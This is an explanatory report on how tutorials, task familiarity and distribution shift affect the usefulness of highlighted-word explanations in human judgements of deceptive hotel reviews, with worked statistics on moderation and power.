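# How Tutorials, Task Familiarity and Distribution Shift Change the Effect of Highlighted Words on Human Decisions

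## What are word highlights, and how can another factor change their effect?

Word highlights are coloured marks on the words that most influenced a machine learning model's prediction about a text. Designers add them to tools that help people judge a text, for example whether a review is fake, hoping that people will decide better if they can see what the model's answer was based on. Experiments have had mixed results, which may be partly because they differed in the training people had, what people already believed about the task, and how closely the test items resembled the model's training data.

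In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people decide whether the writer of a hotel review really stayed at the hotel. One example review begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" and praises a gorgeous, tidy room. The interface colours ten of its words. Red marks the words that a model associates with deceptive reviews ("ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will"), and green marks those it associates with genuine ones ("on", "that" and "very"). A darker shade means a stronger association. The review is deceptive, and the model classifies it correctly.

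This list is of little use to a reader, because a guest at a Chicago hotel has every reason to name the city and "very" has no obvious connection to honesty. The associations come from how the dataset was made. It holds 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 deceptive ones, all about 20 hotels in Chicago, and researchers had crowd workers write the deceptive ones by imagining a stay. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, point to this origin and to the fact that people writing fiction tend to leave out specifics such as the street or the neighbourhood, which leaves only the city's name. The colouring shows the reader an association but not the reason for it.

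These highlights are signed, which means that their colour, red or green, shows which answer a word counts toward. Lai, Liu and Tan also tested unsigned highlights, which use shades of blue to show only how important a word is.

### How a program chooses the words

Highlights come from feature attribution methods, which give each input feature (here, each word) a weight for its influence on a prediction. The program colours the words with the largest weights.

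The simplest source is a linear classifier over a bag of words, a representation that records which words a text contains and ignores their order. The classifier computes a score

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ records the presence of word $j$, $w_j$ is the weight that the model learned for that word, and $b$ is a constant. Suppose that a positive score means "deceptive". The program ranks the words of the review by the size of $w_j$, ignoring the sign, and colours the top ten, red where $w_j$ is positive and green where it is negative. Nothing here is an approximation, since the weights are the model. But "Chicago" has the same weight in every review, whatever stands around it.

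Neural networks have no such list of weights. LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, builds one for a single text at a time. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs every copy through the model. Then it fits a small linear model $g$ to the answers, choosing the weights that make this sum small:

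$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output for copy $z$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a factor that gives more influence to copies closer to the original text $x$. LIME caps the number of words to keep the explanation short. The linear fit's weights can be positive or negative, so LIME highlights have a sign. The weights apply only near $x$, and if the model is strongly non-linear even there, no linear fit will describe it well.

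Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Readers can see that the word isn't evidence of atheism, so highlighting it reveals a fault in the model. "Chicago" looks just as arbitrary, but it is a real clue within its dataset.

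Attention weights are a third source. Many neural networks for text build their prediction from a weighted average of internal representations, one per word. The network computes a raw score $e_i$ for each word and turns it into a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

An exponential is always positive, so each weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The weight determines how much of a word's representation enters the average. The representation's content and the later layers determine whether it pushes the prediction toward "deceptive" or "genuine". Because $\alpha_i$ contains no information about that content or those layers, highlights from raw attention are unsigned.

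A heavily weighted word can count against the model's answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked for this by removing the feature with the largest weight and measuring the model's confidence in its original answer. If confidence rises, the feature counted against that answer. Among nine attribution methods across six tasks, raw attention did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient, a measure of how the output responds to a small change in the weight, restores a sign and removed much of the problem. Researchers also dispute whether the size of an attention weight shows how important a word is. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often do not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce the same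 prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that such results do not rule attention out as an explanation, and the tests they proposed for when it can serve as one.

The choice among these methods determines which words are highlighted. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, listed the ten most important words in a review of a burrito restaurant for several models and methods. For BERT, a neural network that reads words in context, the attention list and the LIME list share only one word, "enough". The attention list also includes a full stop. Two experiments on "highlights" may therefore have shown participants quite different things.

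### The usual experiment

Much of the later work on hotel reviews follows the design of the experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019). Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the collection and kept the other 320 reviews for testing. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each person one kind of help or none, with 80 people in each condition. In a short training phase, participants judged three reviews and saw the correct answer after each. In the prediction phase, they judged 20 test reviews and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. Highlights or predicted labels (the model's answers) shown during the prediction phase are called real-time assistance. A tutorial is a training session before the prediction phase, with rules, worked examples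 or both.

Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of items that people judge correctly, and agreement, the share on which they give the model's answer. Agreement is a sensible measure of reliance only when the interface shows the model's answer. Lai and Tan call it "trust", though it records what people did rather than how they felt. Agreement on items the model gets wrong is called overreliance, or "overtrust" in some papers.

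The random split between training and test reviews favours the model. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that it produces test items that follow the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution items). A model in use is often given items that do not (out-of-distribution items), and its accuracy can drop sharply under this distribution shift. For instance, in reviews of New York hotels, "Chicago" might be a specific comparison that only a real traveller would make.

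The kind of task also matters. In an emulation task, such as naming the topic of an article, the correct answers come from human judgement, which the model imitates. In a discovery task, such as detecting fake hotel reviews, they come from outside events, in this case whether the writer stayed at the hotel. A model may then find patterns that people do not know. Chen and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. Judging whether a review is favourable is near the emulation end because most readers can do it, even though the author's rating determines the correct answer.

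### Three comparisons with different answers

"Do highlights help?" can mean at least three things, and the answer can be yes for one meaning and no for another in the same experiment. Lai and Tan's results show how far the answers can differ. The figures are percentages, and a heatmap is a highlight whose shade varies with the size of the weight.

| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
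|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 51.1 | – | – |
| Highlights, one shade | 55.9 | – | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6 | – | – |
| Predicted label | 61.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| Label and random heatmap | 69.3 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5 | 79.4 | 74.1 |
| Label and statement of model's accuracy | 74.6 | 81.1 | 69.8 |
| Model alone | 87.0 | – | – |

Compared with no help, the heatmap raises accuracy by 6.5 points from a baseline close to chance. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of highlights on decisions, because the training reviews had the same interface as the test reviews, so people in the heatmap group also saw highlights while they learned. Lai and Tan deliberately kept the highlights unsigned to avoid revealing the predicted label. Signed highlights can reveal it, so comparing them with no help also measures the effect of seeing the model's answer. In the Chicago review, for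 example, seven of the ten coloured words are red, and a reader can get the model's answer by counting colours without understanding any of the words.

To find out what highlights add once people know the model's answer, the right baseline is the predicted label alone. Here the heatmap adds 10.6 points, which looks like the better result. The agreement columns spoil it. With the heatmap, people followed the model more often when it was right (by 14.3 points) and also when it was wrong (by 14.1 points). Since the model is right on 87% of the reviews, following it more often raises accuracy whether or not anyone can tell its good answers from its bad ones:

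$$0.87 \times 14.3 - 0.13 \times 14.1 \approx 10.6$$

A heatmap on randomly chosen words produced 7.4 points of the total 10.6-point gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on which words were highlighted. People seem to have taken something from the real weights, which added about 3 points, but it did not make them better at catching the model's errors.

Assisted people can also be compared with the model working alone. The accuracy gain, as this report calls it, is the assisted person's accuracy minus the model's on the same items. Liu, Lai and Tan's line of work treats this difference as the gap to close. For the label with heatmap, it is 72.5 − 87.0, or −14.5 points. People were more accurate with help than without it, but still less accurate than the model alone. When a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone, researchers call this complementary performance.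 *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eight earlier tests of explanations, in tasks from medical risk to house prices, and found complementary performance in none of them.

In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the model was about as accurate as people. Teams of a person and the model were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, two of which involved judging whether a review was favourable. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's answer and its confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. In Lai and Tan's study, by contrast, highlights improved accuracy over showing the label alone, but people remained less accurate than the model.

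### When one factor changes the effect of another

A moderator is a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. A tutorial moderates the effect of highlights if the benefit of highlights differs between people who had the tutorial and people who did not. Showing that people do better after a tutorial is not enough. Moderation is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes four groups. The accuracies below are invented.

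| | No highlights | Highlights | Effect of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Tutorial | 60 | 72 | 12 |

Without highlights, the tutorial raises accuracy by 5 points. It also raises the effect of highlights from 10 points to 12, so the moderation is 2 points. In a study with only the two highlight groups, researchers would see accuracy rise from 65 to 72 with the tutorial. They might conclude that the tutorial had taught people to read the highlights, even though 5 of those 7 points would have appeared without them. In a study with only the two tutorial groups, researchers would see that highlights help trained people by 12 points, but they couldn't tell whether training changed that effect.

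Moderation is also hard to detect. With 80 people per group and 20 items each, each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points from chance, even if everyone is equally able. Moderation is measured as a difference between two differences, which combines the errors of four groups. Its standard error is therefore about 2.4 points, more than the 2-point effect in the example. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% level, a study would need about 900 people in each group. A null result from a study of ordinary size therefore does not rule out a modest moderating effect.

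The same arithmetic applies to task familiarity and distribution shift. The rows of the table would be novices and experts, or in-distribution and out-of-distribution items, instead of the tutorial conditions.

Lai and Tan found that highlights alone helped people only slightly in detecting deceptive hotel reviews. They suspected that even this gain might have vanished without the three training reviews, from which one participant had learned that deceptive reviews were full of "my" and "I". They suggested tutorials to teach people what the highlights mean, and Lai, Liu and Tan built and tested such tutorials the following year.

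## Does a tutorial make highlights more useful?

Lai and colleagues designed their tutorials to coach people on the model's patterns before they made any decisions, so that they could apply the sound patterns and discount those that were accidents of the dataset. The three experiments that followed show fairly clearly that the tutorials raise people's accuracy, but give much weaker evidence that they change how much highlights help.

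For each experiment, Lai and colleagues recruited 480 participants in the United States through Mechanical Turk, 80 for each of six conditions. People had to pass a few opening questions, for instance about what "deceptive" meant in the study, before they could continue. Each participant judged 20 reviews from the test set and earned $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer. The highlights came from a linear classifier, which was right on 86.3% of the test reviews, and BERT, which was right on 90.9%. Lai and colleagues registered thirteen hypotheses in advance and rejected six.

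### How the tutorials worked

The simplest tutorial was a page of six guidelines that Lai and colleagues condensed from earlier papers on deceptive reviews. According to the guidelines, people who invent a hotel stay focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. They also express stronger emotion and use more verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". People who really stayed give more concrete and spatial detail, with words such as "small", "bathroom" and "location". Participants had to keep the page open for at least 30 seconds.

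Other tutorials used ten reviews from the training data. For each review, the participant guessed whether it was deceptive. The interface then showed the correct answer, the model's prediction and the signed highlights, with a sentence listing which words the model associated with deceptive reviews and which with genuine ones. The model happened to be right on all ten reviews.

Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews in several ways. One group simply had a random draw. Another had reviews chosen by SP-LIME, an algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues published alongside LIME to give people an overall picture of a model. SP-LIME first computes how important each word is across the whole training set:

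$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the importance of word $j$ in review $i$, which is zero if the word is not among that review's top ten. The algorithm then looks for the set $S$ of ten reviews with the highest value of

$$\sum_j \mathbb{1}(\exists\, i \in S : W_{ij} > 0)\; I_j$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if at least one chosen review has word $j$ among its highlights, and 0 otherwise. Each word's importance therefore counts only once, however many chosen reviews highlight it, so the best set covers as many important words as possible. A program can build the set one review at a time, always adding the review that raises the total most. This method guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

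Lai and colleagues also devised a method of their own based on spaced repetition, the finding from education research that people remember material better if they meet it again after a gap. It uses the same word importances but changes the condition for earning them. If $k$ is a review's position in the tutorial, word $j$ counts only when

$$\max\{k : W_{kj} > 0\} - \min\{k : W_{kj} > 0\} \ge 3$$

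In other words, the first and last appearances of the word must be at least three positions apart.

The two rules can lead to different choices of reviews, as in this invented example. Suppose a tutorial has room for four of five reviews, and each highlighted word has a weight of 1.

| Review | Highlighted words |
|---|---|
| A | Chicago, my |
| B | Chicago, my |
| C | location |
| D | bathroom |
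| E | luxury |

"Chicago" and "my" each appear in two reviews, so each has an importance of √2, about 1.41. The other words have an importance of 1. SP-LIME selects C, D, E and either A or B, for a total of 1.41 + 1.41 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5.83. Including both A and B would use up a place without raising the total, because they contain the same words.

Under spaced repetition, SP-LIME's choice scores zero because no word recurs. The best tutorial starts with A, ends with B and has two of the other reviews in between. "Chicago" and "my" each recur three positions later and together score 2.83. They would score zero if A and B were adjacent. The participant sees two words twice but misses one of the other three words.

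### Training without highlights afterwards

In the first experiment, participants judged the 20 test reviews without any help, and only the tutorials differed. All the tutorials used the linear classifier. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, reports the exact means.

| Tutorial | Accuracy (%) | Participants who found it useful (%) |
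|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | – |
| Guidelines | 60.4 | 80.0 |
| Random examples | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8 | 72.5 |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9 | 65.0 |
| Guidelines and spaced-repetition examples | 59.2 | 90.0 |

Lai and colleagues predicted that every tutorial would beat no tutorial, that examples would beat guidelines, and that selected examples would beat random ones. They also expected spaced repetition to beat SP-LIME, and combining examples with guidelines to work best. After correction for multiple comparisons, only guidelines (p = 0.0175) and random examples (p = 0.007) differed significantly from no tutorial. The tutorials did not differ significantly from one another, and random examples had the highest mean.

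A short tutorial does help a little. The five tutorial groups together averaged 59.2%, which is 4.6 points above the control group, a difference of more than three standard errors. Their individual gains range from 3.2 to 6.3 points. Judging by the effect size that Lai and colleagues report, two groups had to differ by about 5 points to pass the corrected test, so the three tutorials that did not pass may still work. Lai and colleagues also call the tutorials similarly effective, but that claim is harder to defend because an experiment of this size would usually miss a difference of 3 points between two of them.

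Selecting the examples carefully may have been unnecessary. A linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every review, so common words with large weights, such as "Chicago" and "my", probably recur in almost any ten reviews. SP-LIME chooses some of its examples to cover rarer words, which participants see once and may forget. This explanation is a guess, and the difference itself may be due to chance.

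Participants' opinions of the tutorials did not reliably indicate which had helped more. Ninety per cent of participants given guidelines with spaced repetition found their tutorial useful, compared with 61.3% of those given random examples, although the random-examples group was slightly more accurate.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the highlights inside the tutorials had any effect. Guidelines contain no highlights but worked about as well as random examples. People in the example groups practised on ten reviews and saw the correct answers, but no group did this without highlights.

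### Highlights after a tutorial

Even with a tutorial, people were about 26 points less accurate than the linear classifier. Lai and colleagues suspected that the patterns were too hard to remember, so in the second experiment they gave most groups some help from the model during the prediction phase. Everyone took the tutorial that combined guidelines with spaced repetition, because participants had liked it best.

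| Real-time assistance after the tutorial | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4 |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8 |
| Signed highlights | 70.7 |
| Signed highlights, predicted label | 72.3 |
| Signed highlights, predicted label, guidelines | 70.5 |
| Signed highlights, predicted label, guidelines, statement of model's accuracy | 74.0 |

Signed highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points, while unsigned highlights did not significantly raise it compared with no assistance (p = 0.67). Once people had signed highlights, nothing else made a significant difference, including the predicted label. Access to the guidelines did not help either, although participants in an earlier think-aloud study had asked for it.

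The failure of unsigned highlights casts doubt on the idea that a tutorial teaches people to use highlights. Participants had just seen ten reviews in which colours showed which answer each word counted toward. If they had remembered which words counted toward which answer, blue marks on the ten most important words should have helped by showing them where to look. Instead, they were 2.6 points less accurate than people who saw no marks.

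Lai and colleagues take a more hopeful view of the signed highlights. In Lai and Tan's earlier experiment, people had only three training reviews, and the best group reached 74.6% accuracy when shown the predicted label and a statement of the model's accuracy. The best group in the new experiment reached 74.0%. A full tutorial apparently did not improve the best accuracy, but it let people come close to it with signed highlights alone. Lai and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people who have not seen the model's answer keep more control over the decision.

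It is doubtful that the model's answer was hidden from people, as the next part explains. The design also has no group that saw the predicted label without highlights, so it can't show what highlights add for trained people who already know the model's answer. Lai and Tan found a gain of 10.6 points in that comparison.

In Lai and colleagues' first experiment, 2 of 480 participants were more accurate than the model on their own 20 reviews. In the second, 26 of the 320 participants with signed highlights were, or 8.1%. Luck could explain this 8.1%, because each person judged only 20 reviews. Among people whose true accuracy is 72%, roughly 5% to 9% should beat a model that is right 86.3% of the time by chance, depending on how closely their answers follow the model's. Lai and colleagues read their results as a sign that people and models may one day outperform models alone, but the results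 don't require that anyone was truly better than the model. On average, even the most accurate group was 12.3 points less accurate than the model.

### Reading the answer off the colours

The sample review about Chicago has seven red words and three green ones, and a participant can infer the model's answer from the majority colour. This will often work for other reviews too, because the linear classifier adds up the weights of the words. But three dark green words can outweigh seven pale red ones, and words outside the top ten also count. A participant who considers the shades as well can infer the model's answer more accurately.

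Counting colours could account for the entire benefit of signed highlights in the second experiment. Suppose that the majority colour always matches the model's answer, that people go along with it on a share $p$ of the reviews, and that they judge the remaining reviews as well as people without assistance. Their accuracy would be

$$86.3\,p + 60.4\,(1 - p)$$

This equals the observed 70.7% if $p$ is about 0.40. If the majority colour were right on only 80% of the reviews, $p$ would have to be about 0.53. So people could reach 70.7% by following the colours on roughly half of the reviews or fewer, without understanding any of the highlighted words.

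This account fits two other results. Unsigned highlights also mark important words but have no colours to count, and they did not help. Adding the predicted label to signed highlights gained only 1.6 points, which makes sense if people could already infer the label from the colours.

However, a person who understood the highlights would produce much the same averages as one who only counted colours. Direction tells the reader something about a word, so even a careful reader who never counts learns more from "Chicago" in red than from "Chicago" in blue. The two kinds of reader should differ on the reviews that the model gets wrong. Someone who counts colours will usually be wrong on these too, while someone who understands the patterns may notice that they don't apply.

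Lai and colleagues report that participants in the second experiment agreed with the model significantly more often when it was right, but this doesn't settle the matter. People who judge 60% of reviews correctly without help would agree with about 60% of the model's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, as long as their errors are unrelated to the model's. If they also tended to follow the colours, that difference would shrink but not disappear.

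### Training with three kinds of highlights

In the third experiment, all participants saw highlights during the prediction phase, and half first took a tutorial with spaced-repetition examples. The highlights came from the linear classifier's weights (signed), BERT's attention (unsigned), or LIME applied to BERT (signed). Participants saw no predicted labels, because BERT is more accurate than the linear classifier and its labels would have given the BERT groups an advantage.

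| Source of highlights | No tutorial (%) | Tutorial (%) | Gain from tutorial (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 64.1 | 72.8 | 8.7 |
| BERT, LIME | 59.2 | 64.9 | 5.7 |
| BERT, attention | 54.1 | 58.2 | 4.1 |

People who received the tutorial were more accurate with all three kinds of highlights, by 6.2 points on average. The tutorial's overall effect was highly significant (p < 0.001), and so was the effect of where the highlights came from. All three preregistered hypotheses held: training helped, highlights from the linear classifier worked better than those from BERT, and highlights from LIME worked better than those from attention.

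BERT makes fewer mistakes than the linear classifier, yet its highlights led to worse decisions. Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models make better explanations for people. Part of the difference surely comes from the missing sign in the attention highlights. But LIME highlights are signed, and after a tutorial people were still 7.9 points less accurate with them than with the linear classifier's highlights. One likely reason is that the linear classifier relies on the same words repeatedly, while the words important to BERT vary more between reviews, so a tutorial prepares people for fewer of the words they will see. Another possibility is that LIME's colours indicate BERT's prediction less reliably, since LIME only approximates the model. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

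The gains in the last column are only weak evidence that a tutorial works better with the linear classifier's highlights than with BERT's. Lai and colleagues report the overall effects of training and source, but don't test whether the effect of training depends on the source. A rough calculation of that interaction from their published means and effect sizes gives p ≈ 0.26. Even the largest contrast, between 8.7 and 4.1 points, is only about 1.6 standard errors. The tutorials also differed, because the examples were selected based on which words each method marks as important. The attention group studied different reviews, with unsigned highlights, so a smaller gain could come from a worse tutorial.

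In the exit survey, 85% of people who trained and worked with the linear classifier's highlights called the tutorial useful, compared with 57.5% for LIME and 47.5% for attention. In the first experiment, 65% of people who took the same kind of tutorial as the linear group, but had no highlights afterwards, called it useful. So people seem to value a tutorial more if they can use it to interpret highlights later. But people's opinions tracked accuracy badly in the first experiment, so this is weak evidence that the tutorial changed what they got from the highlights.

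### The missing comparison

To measure whether a tutorial changes the effect of highlights, a study needs four groups: trained and untrained people, each with and without highlights. None of the three experiments has all four. In the first, nobody had highlights when judging the test reviews; in the second, everybody had training; and in the third, everybody had highlights. The third is the easiest to misread. It shows that trained people did better than untrained people when both had highlights, but training might have helped just as much without them.

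Readers can assemble the four groups from separate experiments. The first and third experiments both include people with no tutorial and people with spaced-repetition examples.

| | No highlights (first experiment) | Linear classifier's highlights (third experiment) | Effect of highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 54.6 | 64.1 | 9.5 |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9 | 72.8 | 14.9 |

The effect of highlights is 5.4 points larger after the tutorial, with a standard error of about 2.7 points. This difference is borderline significant, and it is the best evidence in these data that training makes signed highlights more useful.

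The 5.4-point estimate is also fragile. People weren't randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, so a difference between the two samples could be mistaken for an effect of highlights. For this reason, Lai and colleagues make only qualitative comparisons with Lai and Tan's results. The bottom row could instead use two groups from the second experiment. Among people who had guidelines and spaced repetition, signed highlights raised accuracy by 10.3 points, from 60.4% to 70.7%. That is only 0.8 points more than the 9.5-point gain for people without a tutorial. This tutorial also included guidelines, but it's hard to see why adding them would remove a benefit. Because the estimate falls from 5.4 points to 0.8 when one reasonable pair of groups replaces another, it is weak evidence about whether a tutorial makes highlights more useful.

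The results give no sign that a tutorial made unsigned highlights useful. Untrained people reached 54.1% with BERT's attention highlights and 54.6% without highlights. People trained with spaced-repetition examples reached 58.2% with the highlights and 57.9% without. In the second experiment, the linear classifier's unsigned highlights did not help trained people either. The near-zero effect in untrained people fits Lai and Tan's suspicion that the small benefit of their unsigned highlights depended on the three training reviews, although their highlights came from a different model.

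Even if the 5.4-point difference for signed highlights is real, it may not mean that people understood the highlights better. By the same arithmetic as before, untrained people would have followed the majority colour on about 30% of the reviews, and trained people on about 52%. The tutorial could easily have caused this increase, because it showed participants ten examples in which the model was always right, each with a sentence linking the colours to the two answers. Participants might have learned mainly that the colours were worth following.

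A control group with meaningless highlights would help to rule this out. In Lai and Tan's experiment, heatmaps on random words produced much of the benefit of real ones when people also saw the predicted label. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed the data using a framework based on decision theory and also found that random heatmaps reliably improved people's decisions. A tutorial with random highlights might therefore raise accuracy too. Researchers could test this by highlighting random words in both the tutorial and the real-time assistance for some people, with most of the words coloured to match the model's answer. If those people gained as much from training as people with real highlights, the training would not have taught anyone what the highlighted words mean.

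### How large an effect could these experiments detect?

Even with all four groups, 80 people in each would have been too few to detect a moderate change in the effect of highlights. The calculation depends on how much people's scores vary. The reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11 points within a group in the first two experiments and nearly 13 in the third, so 12 is a fair round number. The standard error of one group's mean is then

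$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 1.34 \text{ points}$$

Combining the errors of the four groups doubles this:

$$\sqrt{4 \times 1.34^2} \approx 2.68 \text{ points}$$

For a result to be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get such a result in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. The smallest effect that researchers could expect to detect is therefore

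$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 2.68 \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

This standard is demanding because the tutorial would have to change the effect of highlights by more than the 4.6 points that tutorials added to unaided accuracy, on average, in the first experiment. If the true change were 5.4 points, an experiment of this size would fail to produce a significant result about half of the time. Detecting that change 80% of the time would take about 155 people per group, or 620 in total.

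More reviews per person would also help. If everyone had the same true accuracy of 60%, luck alone would give scores on 20 reviews a standard deviation of about 11 points. Most of the 12-point standard deviation is therefore noise from the short test rather than real differences between people. With 40 reviews per person and the same 80 people per group, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 5.7 points, assuming people don't get tired and answer carelessly.

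### A complete design, with mushrooms

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, did use all four groups, though with images instead of text. Their 410 participants went on a virtual mushroom hunt, where they had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. An app showed everyone an AI system's classification of each mushroom photo. One group also saw explanations of the classifications, one received additional information about how the AI worked, one got both, and one got neither.

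People with explanations made better decisions than people without, and their trust in the app was more appropriate. Contrary to what Leichtmann and colleagues expected, the educational intervention had no detectable effect on performance. They also did not find that people who knew more about mushrooms or AI did better.

Leichtmann and colleagues taught people about the AI, whereas Lai and colleagues taught them which features of a review to look for and had some of them practise on examples. The mushroom result therefore doesn't show that hotel-review tutorials are useless too. A person can know how an image classifier works without knowing how to interpret a coloured patch on a mushroom's cap, so a better comparison would be a lesson on the visible signs of a poisonous mushroom, with the app's highlights marking those signs.

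Education could also change the effect of explanations without having an effect on average. For example, it might help people who see explanations and distract people who don't, and the two effects would cancel out. With about 102 people in each of four groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of education of about 0.28 standard deviations. A change in the effect of explanations, which is the question here, would have to be twice as large, 0.55 standard deviations, for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

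The benefit of explanations in this study can't be credited to highlights either, because participants saw attributions and similar example images together. The same research group later tested the two separately in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, which compared three kinds of explanation in the mushroom task with 501 participants. One was Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the classification and is the nearest equivalent to highlighted words. Similar example images improved decisions the most, and the results cast doubt on how useful Grad-CAM maps are to ordinary users. The examples may well account for much of the benefit in the earlier study.

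### Later experiments that hold training constant

More recent experiments have improved other parts of the design but have not varied the training. In *CoAX* (2026), 335 participants tried to guess an AI's decisions. All of them completed a tutorial on the interface and then two sessions, each of which began with ten practice trials with feedback. In the groups that had explanations, people then answered 18 questions with the explanation on screen and 18 without it, while a comparison group never saw an explanation. Testing people both ways is a good way to separate what they have learned from what they can only do with the explanation in front of them. But the task was to guess the AI's answer rather than the correct one, so reading the answer off the colours would be a good strategy.

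Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, asked participants to judge whether short news-style items were true, showed them one of five displays, and asked them to judge the items again. The displays ranged from no AI advice to a prediction with highlighted words, which in some cases were revealed one after another. The highlights used weights from SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides a prediction among the words according to a rule from game theory. AI assistance did not improve accuracy overall. When the advice was wrong, participants' final judgments agreed with it about 61% of the time, whether they had seen ordinary highlights or only the prediction. Yao is cautious about comparing the displays because each condition included only a modest number of items with wrong advice.

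A tutorial experiment could usefully ask participants for an unaided judgement first, as Yao does. Researchers could then compare each person's accuracy before and after the highlights appear, and check whether it improves more among people who had a tutorial. Two groups would be enough because each participant would serve as their own control, and much of the luck in a short test would cancel out because people judge the same items twice. However, some people will stick to their first answer, which could make highlights look less useful than they are when people see them from the start.

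## What do people learn from a training session with highlights?

Someone who works through ten highlighted hotel reviews may learn something about the task, such as that people who invent a stay rarely describe the bathroom. They may learn enough about the model to predict how it will classify a new review, rightly or wrongly. Or they may memorise cue words, such as "Chicago" for deceptive, without knowing why a word matters or how the model weighs it against the rest of the text. The few relevant experiments suggest that people learn cue words and simple rules fairly easily, but not how a model reaches its answers.

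### Telling the three apart

The usual measure, accuracy on new reviews without help, can rise with any of the three. The linear classifier that Lai and colleagues used was right on 86.3% of the test reviews, so people who learn to imitate it will also get better at recognising fakes. Suppose that a person simply tries to answer as the model would, and succeeds on a share $q$ of the reviews, whether or not the model is right about them. The person is correct when they match a right answer or fail to match a wrong one, so their accuracy is

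$$0.863\,q + 0.137\,(1 - q)$$

By this formula, $q$ is about 0.56 for untrained people, who were 54.6% accurate, and about 0.65 for people trained with random examples, who were 60.9% accurate. The whole gain could therefore come from people matching the model on nine more reviews in every hundred, without learning anything about deception.

Other tests can separate the three, provided that the highlights are gone by then.

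| Test without highlights | Learned the task | Learned the model | Memorised cue words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reviews that the model gets wrong | Better than untrained people | Worse | Usually worse |
| Predict the model's answer when a cue word points one way and the other words outweigh it | Unclear | Right | Wrong |
| Say which answer "Chicago" counts toward | May not know | Knows | Knows |

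The reviews that the model gets wrong are again the most useful. With the values of $q$ above, people's accuracy on them would fall from about 44% to 35% after training. Each group in Lai and colleagues' first experiment should have given about 220 answers to such reviews, so a first step would be to split the existing results by whether the model was right.

It is easier to test whether people memorised words. *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024) describes an experiment in which some people had help only during training. After each training example, a quiz asked participants to choose one positive and one negative feature. Such a quiz keeps people's attention on the features, but a test of memory would have to come later.

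### What people said while they judged reviews

Before their large experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students, most of them in computer science, to think aloud. Each student took one of four tutorials. Eight got the guidelines and twelve got highlighted examples, including four who got both. They then judged 20 test reviews and explained each answer in the form "I think the review is ... because ..."

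All eight people with guidelines remembered a couple of the rules and applied them. Seven of the twelve who had seen examples matched words from memory. One of them explained, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

All twelve were unsure why the words were highlighted and made up reasons to help them remember the words. Some people who had never seen the guidelines came up with much the same ideas. One complained that a review "didn't have anything specific to offer", which is close to the rule about concrete detail. Another developed a theory about review length, which the guidelines don't mention.

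Highlighted examples seem to teach mostly cue words, and guidelines teach rules. But remembering a rule doesn't require much understanding either. One participant read the rules but skipped the box that explained what "deceptive" meant. Halfway through the session, he wondered aloud whether a computer had written the reviews. Lai and colleagues added questions about what the word meant to the later experiments.

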